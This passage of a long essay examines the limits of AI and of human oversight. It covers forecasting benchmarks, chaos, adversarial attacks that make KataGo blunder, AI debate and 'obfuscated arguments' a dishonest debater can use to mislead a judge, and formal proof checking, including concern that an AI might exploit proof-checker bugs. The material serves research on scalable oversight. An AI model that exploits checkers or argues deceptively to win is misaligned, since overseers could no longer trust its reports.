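Skill can reduce only the second term. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent expects 0.22. If the best people are usually that close, AI could barely improve on them. But *p* depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who has read the local election returns may correctly put the chance at 95 per cent, which lowers the first term to about 0.05. Some of the error that looks irreducible to a person with only an afternoon for research may therefore disappear for a system that can read far more.

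AI caught up with people at forecasting faster than expected. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that models could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records, on the institute's own benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

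Superforecasters are a demanding standard. The same article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That gap shows that most forecasters are not near any limit.

There are reasons for caution about the AI results, though. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had been resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. He attributes AI's main advantage to speed and capacity. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week, such as reading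 Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and it can use detailed analysis where a person has to use judgment.

The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* treats Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or about to be. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, but it compared AI with people working without AI assistance. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers trained people in general, with particular emphasis on teams and on people with simple automated tools. AI has matched superforecasters on a benchmark and won one tournament on mixed subjects, which doesn't quite refute their prediction but makes it seem much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

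Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have answered these results directly. *At a glance* lists the essays they consider most important, and none of the titles refers to the results. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeats the wider thesis that AI will transform society over decades, because so much has to happen between a new capability and its effects. That thesis could be true even if both predictions fail.

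We do not yet know whether AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts an answer within a year or two, as AI either keeps improving or levels off at or slightly above the human level, which would mean people were already near the limit.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that people surpass AI in kind. They say AI predicts from past data and is therefore largely backward-looking and imitative, while people can reason from a theory about what causes what. A person can believe something that the existing data don't support, which Felin and Holweg call data-belief asymmetry, and then run experiments to produce the missing data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In the 1890s, failed attempts and the opinion of eminent scientists gave little reason to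 expect success, but the Wright brothers thought it was possible. When published figures on lift turned out to be unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

As a description of a model that only predicts the next word of existing text, this has some force. AlphaZero doesn't fit it, because it learned chess without any human games and generated all its own data. Results in open mathematics are another difficulty for the argument. The writer of Telling the Future had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, and changed his mind after they solved important open problems. (FrontierMath scores are weaker evidence here, since its problems mostly have answers that somebody already knows.)

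In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on a language model, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. The evaluator supplied data that didn't exist before, much as the wind tunnel did. AI that can test its ideas can therefore do more than extend the past, so the strict version of Felin and Holweg's claim is wrong.

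A weaker version of the argument still holds, because solving a mathematics problem, even a famous one with a machine-written proof, doesn't show that AI can choose an unpopular theory about the world and work out how to test it. People posed the problem of multiplying grids of numbers in fewer steps, and they wrote the program that evaluated the answers. A computer can check a proposed method in seconds, while the Wright brothers had to decide which quantities were worth measuring, build the equipment and risk their lives in the aircraft.

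Forecasting offers some evidence on how well AI reasons about causes. An ordinary question asks whether a party will win an election, while a conditional one asks how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind superforecasters. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should measure conditional forecasts better. Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause, though, because whatever helps a party win may also affect the economy.

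## Which limits bind machines as well?

A machine could reason about causes better than any person and still face limits set by mathematics and physics. Some problems take more steps than any computer could finish in a reasonable time, and some events depend on details too small to measure.

### Problems that outgrow every computer

Suppose a haulier wants to know whether some of the packages in a depot add up to exactly the weight a lorry can carry. Each package can go on the lorry or stay behind, so *n* packages allow 2ⁿ possible loads. A computer that tries a billion loads a second takes about a second to check every load for 30 packages, 37 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100.

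A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more packages in the same time, because ten more packages multiply the number of possible loads by 1,024. A better method, from the 1970s, helps more. It lists the possible loads for each half of the packages and looks for two that add up to the right weight, which takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. For 60 packages that is about a billion steps, which cuts the time from 37 years to seconds. But every two added packages still double the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about 20 more packages in the same time.

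Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method solves it in time that grows no faster than a power of its size. The haulier's problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most specialists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. People face the same obstacle. One theory of human rationality holds that people cope with hard decisions by choosing from a toolbox of mental shortcuts. *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017) reports that Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and colleagues found that this theory itself contains an NP-hard problem.

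But the label "NP-hard" describes a problem's hardest cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Real cases often have structure that a good method can exploit. Showing that a particular task is out of reach therefore requires showing that the cases it involves are hard.

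Other problems have no general method of solution. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) accepts that no amount of intelligence changes this, but points out that a machine could be superintelligent without solving such problems.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

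In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a decoy.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples that pair a situation *s* with what a person did in it. From these she has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

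P(*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*) ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set that would count as human-like in situation *s*, so the fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny and may shrink as the situation size *n* grows, but no faster than an inverse power of *n*. Dr Ingenia only has to beat chance by this margin, so if she can't do even that, real engineers can't build a convincing imitation of a person.

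The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives examples with yes-or-no answers and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could solve the problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable if the usual conjectures hold, so she can't have such a method.

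Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof makes an unstated change to where the examples come from. The informal argument uses examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires the method to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources are unlearnable in practice, such as a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on scrambled data. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

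To illustrate the flaw, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even show that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour must contain unlearnable cases because people can carry out any algorithm, including scrambling functions. His doubt rests partly on how limited working memory is. People do long calculations on paper, and the learner's task may become much easier if the examples include the written steps. He thinks a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for inductive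 bias, since a learner whose assumptions suit the data can succeed where a blind search fails. A summary of a lecture by van Rooij in the Dutch publication Neerlandistiek (2024) includes a qualification of this kind, that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The objection doesn't show that AI can learn human-like cognition, and he doesn't claim that it does. Both sides can agree that no learner suits every kind of data, and that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable or impossible. Even a valid proof would apply only to imitating people, and AlphaZero became far better than people at chess without imitating anyone.

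Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility on different grounds. They hold that humans are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that rising benchmark scores prove little because the tests are often flawed or have leaked into training data. Their criticism of benchmarks is partly fair, since FrontierMath contained errors. But people get by in an open-ended world without an accurate model of it, so it is unclear why a machine would need one.

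### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaos theory gives a more precise account of what no model can do. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ is the rate of growth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size one can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

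*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because δ is inside the logarithm, making a measurement a thousand times as accurate extends the horizon by only ln(1,000)/λ, or 6.9/λ, which is about ten times the period in which errors double. Better instruments therefore help the forecaster as little as a faster computer helps the haulier.

Heninger (2023) works through an example in an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. If the ball is off course by a small distance *d*, it meets the curved edge at a slightly different place, where the surface is tilted by at least *d*/*R* more or less. The bounce doubles this angle, and by the time the ball has travelled 5 cm to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or 5*d*. The error therefore grows at least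 fivefold with every bounce. With a tolerated error of 2 cm, the formula gives these horizons:

| Initial error | Predictable bounces |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 mm | about 3 |
| 0.0001 mm | about 8 |
| 0.0000001 mm (the width of an atom) | about 12 |

No person or machine can do much better than the last row. Quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. The rules of the game are simple and fully known, and further thought would not help.

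Weather is the classic real example of chaos limiting prediction. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place when forecasting more than about 10 days ahead. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable. For example, a forecaster can say how often it usually rains in spring without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next spring. A superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed.

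The argument that limits on prediction also limit skill is weaker. Heninger argues that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a forum version of his essay, objected that his own example contradicts this. He acknowledges that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a predictable ramp. Frequent small corrections can also replace a long forecast, as when engineers confine the chaotic plasma in experimental fusion reactors by measuring and correcting it at high speed.

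*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent the planning humans already do. The open question is how much predictable structure people have yet to find, and chaos theory doesn't answer it.

Chaos also limits how well an AI can predict people. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that chaos among neurons amplifies errors in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI therefore could not plan a manipulation by rehearsing it on an exact simulation of its target. But the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments outdid elite debaters without one. A persuader can read each reply and adjust, so it does not need to predict the whole conversation.

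Machines react quickly, which gives them an advantage when control depends on rapid correction. But this kind of control also makes their work harder to approve in advance, because an overseer who asks for the plan may get only a rule for reacting to events that nobody can predict exactly.

### Physics and the pace of experiments

Physics limits all computing. Light travels only 15 cm during one cycle of a processor running at two billion cycles a second, so a signal needs at least 2,000 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres wide. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, though today's chips use far more. Yampolskiy accepts that such ultimate limits exist but suspects that they are too remote to affect how AI develops.

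Experiments are a nearer constraint, because many facts come only from them and they take time however fast the experimenter thinks. A commenter on Heninger's essay notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 1 per cent. AI can save more time by choosing better experiments, running many at once or replacing some with simulations. Still, a trial of whether a treatment prevents relapses for five years will last at least five years. An overseer may have to wait just as long to learn whether the machine's advice was good.

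### Superhuman programs that blunder

These limits all concern problems that are hard for both people and machines. A machine can also fail at an easy problem, even in a field where it is much better than people. The clearest evidence comes from Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which had learned Go by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat it. An adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond, but couldn't read the network's weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

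Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary tricked a version of KataGo that does not search ahead into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it surround and capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Adversaries trained with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined 10 million positions before each move.

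Most amateurs can beat the adversaries, yet the adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts learned to capture rings of stones in the same way and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A likely reason for KataGo's weakness is that it had rarely faced such odd play when it practised against itself.

The weakness proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried three defences. They trained KataGo on positions built to show the attack, put it through repeated rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them, and switched its neural network to a transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but the researchers could train new adversaries that reliably beat every defended version by causing blunders that people would not make. On their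 website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they report as an encouraging sign that defending against any single fixed attack was quick and easy.

These results first appeared in June 2024, and newer programs may do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still cites the original win rate against KataGo, and nobody appears to have published a defence that withstands new attacks.

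Before 2022, an overseer who judged KataGo by its results against strong players would have had good reason to trust it. But those players played normally and would seldom have found the ring attack by chance. A weakness like this matters most where someone has a motive to look for it, as a fraudster or a hostile government might.

A human overseer watching the game might not have prevented the loss. An amateur could see that KataGo was not responding to a threat to a ring of stones, but many of the best machine moves also look wrong to people. An overseer who never intervened would lose to the ring attack, while overruling every surprising move would throw away the program's advantage. Checking moves with a second program could also fail, because the attack worked against superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against.

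## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

People often can't tell whether a Go program's surprising move is brilliant or a blunder, but some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a lifetime.

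The haulier looking for a load of exactly the right weight can also check a proposed load in a minute, by adding up the weights. Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly.

A "no" answer may have no such evidence. If no load has exactly the right weight, the haulier can't confirm this by weighing one load, and may have to search through an enormous number of possible loads. Overseers often need to confirm a "no", for instance that a program has no security hole or that a treatment has no dangerous side effect. Anyone who finds a security hole can demonstrate it, but showing that there are none can take more work than writing the program did.

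### Where checking stays hard

A long plan is hard to check because its steps affect one another. A reviewer can confirm that each stage of a ten-year building programme fits the budget. But whether the stages work together depends on how suppliers, residents and later governments respond, and often the only way to test that fully is to carry out the plan.

Research taste, the ability to choose questions worth pursuing, is similarly hard to check. METR's staff could tell that the AI evaluations designed by models were useless, but they design such evaluations for a living. Even experts may not be able to tell an excellent research proposal from a merely plausible one until somebody has done the research. And when a decision's effects take years to appear, even a very capable reviewer has to wait to see them.

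### How debate is meant to help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to help a person check the first. The person asks a question, and the two systems argue for different answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and each can attack what the other has said. The person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems by having them debate each other repeatedly, and one side's win counts as the other's loss. The hope is that lying becomes a losing strategy, because the opponent gains by exposing the lie.

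Suppose two debaters disagree about where the ball ends up after a million swaps of the five cups, and the judge has time to check only one swap. The judge asks both where the ball was after 500,000 swaps. If they agree, the dispute began in the second half of the list; otherwise, it began in the first. The judge then asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. Twenty halvings reduce a million swaps to one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The debaters agree where the ball was before that swap but disagree about where it went, so the judge looks up the swap in the list.

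The judge never has to look at the other 999,999 swaps. The honest debater has followed the ball throughout and can give its correct position at every midpoint. Any account that leads to a false final answer must contain an error at some swap, which is why this method works.

Irving and colleagues also compare debate to a result in complexity theory. A judge whose time grows only as a power of the question's length can answer questions in NP if someone supplies the evidence. With debate, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows as a power of the question's length, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most specialists believe, many more questions.

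Debate can let a judge check a claim that has no short proof, as the board game Hex shows. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. No short list of moves proves that one player can force a win from a given position, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply. But two debaters can play the game out, and the judge only has to see who connected their sides. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats two-player games in general as debates about which side wins.

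The result assumes optimal play. If the player with the winning position blunders, the judge sees that player lose and draws the wrong conclusion. Real systems can't play perfectly on the hardest problems in PSPACE. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras weakened this assumption with a form of debate in which the honest side needs only moderate computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Their method suits tasks like the cups, where both sides can follow an agreed procedure whose steps a person can judge.

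### Flaws that neither side can find

The main objection to debate is that an argument can be wrong without anyone being able to find the error. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others described these "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after testing debate with people.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains one. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know where the factor is and can only guess which half to dispute. After about 1,000 halvings, a single candidate remains, and the judge can test it with one division. The honest debater has almost no chance of guessing right every time, so the judge will almost certainly find that the candidate is not a factor, as the dishonest debater claimed. Cross-examining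 the dishonest debater doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either.

In this example, the honest debater can also win by using a quick test that shows a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Many scientific and strategic questions have no such test. Without one, a judge who accepts every long argument in which the opponent finds no flaw will accept some false ones, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting sound ones too.

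*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds to this problem with a form of debate that doesn't require finding the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and labels its probability too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't reliably identify which estimates are wrong, so a hidden flaw no longer gives it an advantage. An honest system can then win with about as much computation as its opponent.

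The most important condition for this guarantee is stability, meaning roughly that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 independent claims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion has a 37 per cent chance of being true. At 99.999 per cent each, the chance is 99 per cent. An estimator is unlikely to distinguish such similar probabilities reliably, so a true conclusion that can only be supported this way may fail to convince the judge. The judge also has to be right about the small claims at the end, and training has to produce systems that play the game well.

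A long mathematical proof seems to be an extreme case of an unstable argument, because one false step can invalidate it. For 50 years, mathematicians have dealt with proofs too long to check by hand, and they have found a different solution.

### Proofs too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could go through it and see that the conclusion follows. He accepted the theorem, but argued that belief in it rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as belief in an experimental result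 depends on trust in the instruments.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon, who is right so often that the others start to accept results merely because he says he has checked them. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer differed from relying on Simon. His question applies even more directly to AI systems, which can also present a result without a proof that anyone else can follow. But proofs that people can follow can also be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later.

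In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, who worked for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

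Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so he and a large team rewrote the proof in a form that a computer could check in full, finishing in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem. A formal proof spells out every definition and step in a language with exact rules, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The author's reliability therefore doesn't matter, whether the author is Hales, Simon or a language model.

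### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, it helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), it described the October manuscripts as raw research data, so other people had to do much of the checking.

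Many of the results had formal proofs in Lean, the most widely used language for such proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22 per cent. But 162 is 44 per cent of 372, so the website may have divided a number of results by a number of manuscripts. On either count, more than half had no machine-checked proof.

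One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, while Infobae reports that outside experts found it. None of the three manuscripts had a Lean proof. More errors could spread in the same way because the results often build on one another. Leech and colleagues point to a 62-page solution of a famous problem about equations with fractional solutions. The solution depended on two other new results in the release that no one had confirmed.

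Independent mathematicians have confirmed only a small part of the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

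The result experts have examined most closely concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. This proof has a Lean version, and a second manuscript proves a still weaker bound of 11/12 by a different route. Number theorists have worked through the ideas and found what one of them, Alexander Dunn, called "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* reports that by late October Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it.

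Nearly two weeks after the release, specialists were only starting to understand a single result. The model had taken about three hours to produce a typical result, though the 7/8 result was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much longer. It may now take people longer to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose than it takes a machine to find it.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

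Lean can show that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because no even prime is greater than 2, and a computer would accept a proof of it. A formal version of a deep theorem can become trivial in the same way if someone accidentally includes a condition that nothing satisfies. Lean's conventions can also mislead a careless reader. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when Lean subtracts natural numbers.

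Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, noted that nobody had tested the release systematically. Checking that the statements match the problems is still far less work than checking the proofs. The formal statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, while the written proof is 199 pages long.

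The same problem arises when engineers use formal proofs to check software. Suppose they prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time would also pass, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original numbers. Somebody has to notice the omission. A complete specification for a program like Bun would have to describe every behaviour that users rely on. Some of the 19 regressions after Bun's rewrite involved behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

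*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Later proofs build on earlier definitions, so a poor definition can affect far more than the theorem it was written for.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published 17 million lines of Lean but no readable proof, because Claude's attempts to write one had run to over 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

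A day later, volunteers who develop and use Lean certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests set out in the Xena post:

| What had to be true | How they checked it |
| --- | --- |
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics |
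| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a different one | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Only the first test depended mainly on human judgment, and experts had approved the statement before anyone had a proof to promote. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the conclusion as a new axiom. One of the independent checkers finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes, while a person would need 197 days just to read it at one line per second without a break.

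Proof checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one try unless someone had asked it to. He responded by building a checker, con-leche, and formally proving that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that several checkers written separately in different languages are also unlikely to share a bug.

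This seems a good answer to Tymoczko. The Martians have to take Simon's word, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check on Alpöge's proof without trusting him, Claude or Anthropic. A machine can also check a long proof faster than people can check a much shorter one. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through it after the communities had certified the 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

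The communities' certificate gives confidence that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that the mathematician James Maynard made this distinction and said that people still had to find the essential ideas in the code. An overseer usually needs the explanation to decide whether to extend a design to new conditions, but not to know whether a theorem is true.

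### Research without a checker

Most research produces no formal statement for a machine to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given research questions from unpublished work in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

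Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. But the people who rejected these results had already worked on the same questions, so they could have done the work themselves. An overseer without that experience could have confirmed that the code ran and still accepted both results.

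## What happened when weaker judges supervised stronger systems?

It is hard to test how well people oversee work they could not have done themselves, because only someone who knows the right answers can count the overseer's mistakes.

Experimenters create an artificial gap between the judge and the system. Some let the system read a document that the judge can't see. Others use a method called sandwiching. They choose a task on which the system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, let ordinary people work with the system, and have experts grade the results.

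In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple form of sandwiching, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered specialist exam questions, and questions about passages they had too little time to read. When they could chat with an unreliable language model, they did substantially better than on their own, and better than the model alone. The model made mistakes but was not trying to mislead them.

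Experiments on debate usually compare it with a harder case called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. That answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and chose again afterwards.

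Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after, but made the judges more confident.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. This group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. In the final answers alone, debate leads by about nine percentage points, and groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance.

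When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, accuracy rose to 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the judgments remained. Groups that voted after reading the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

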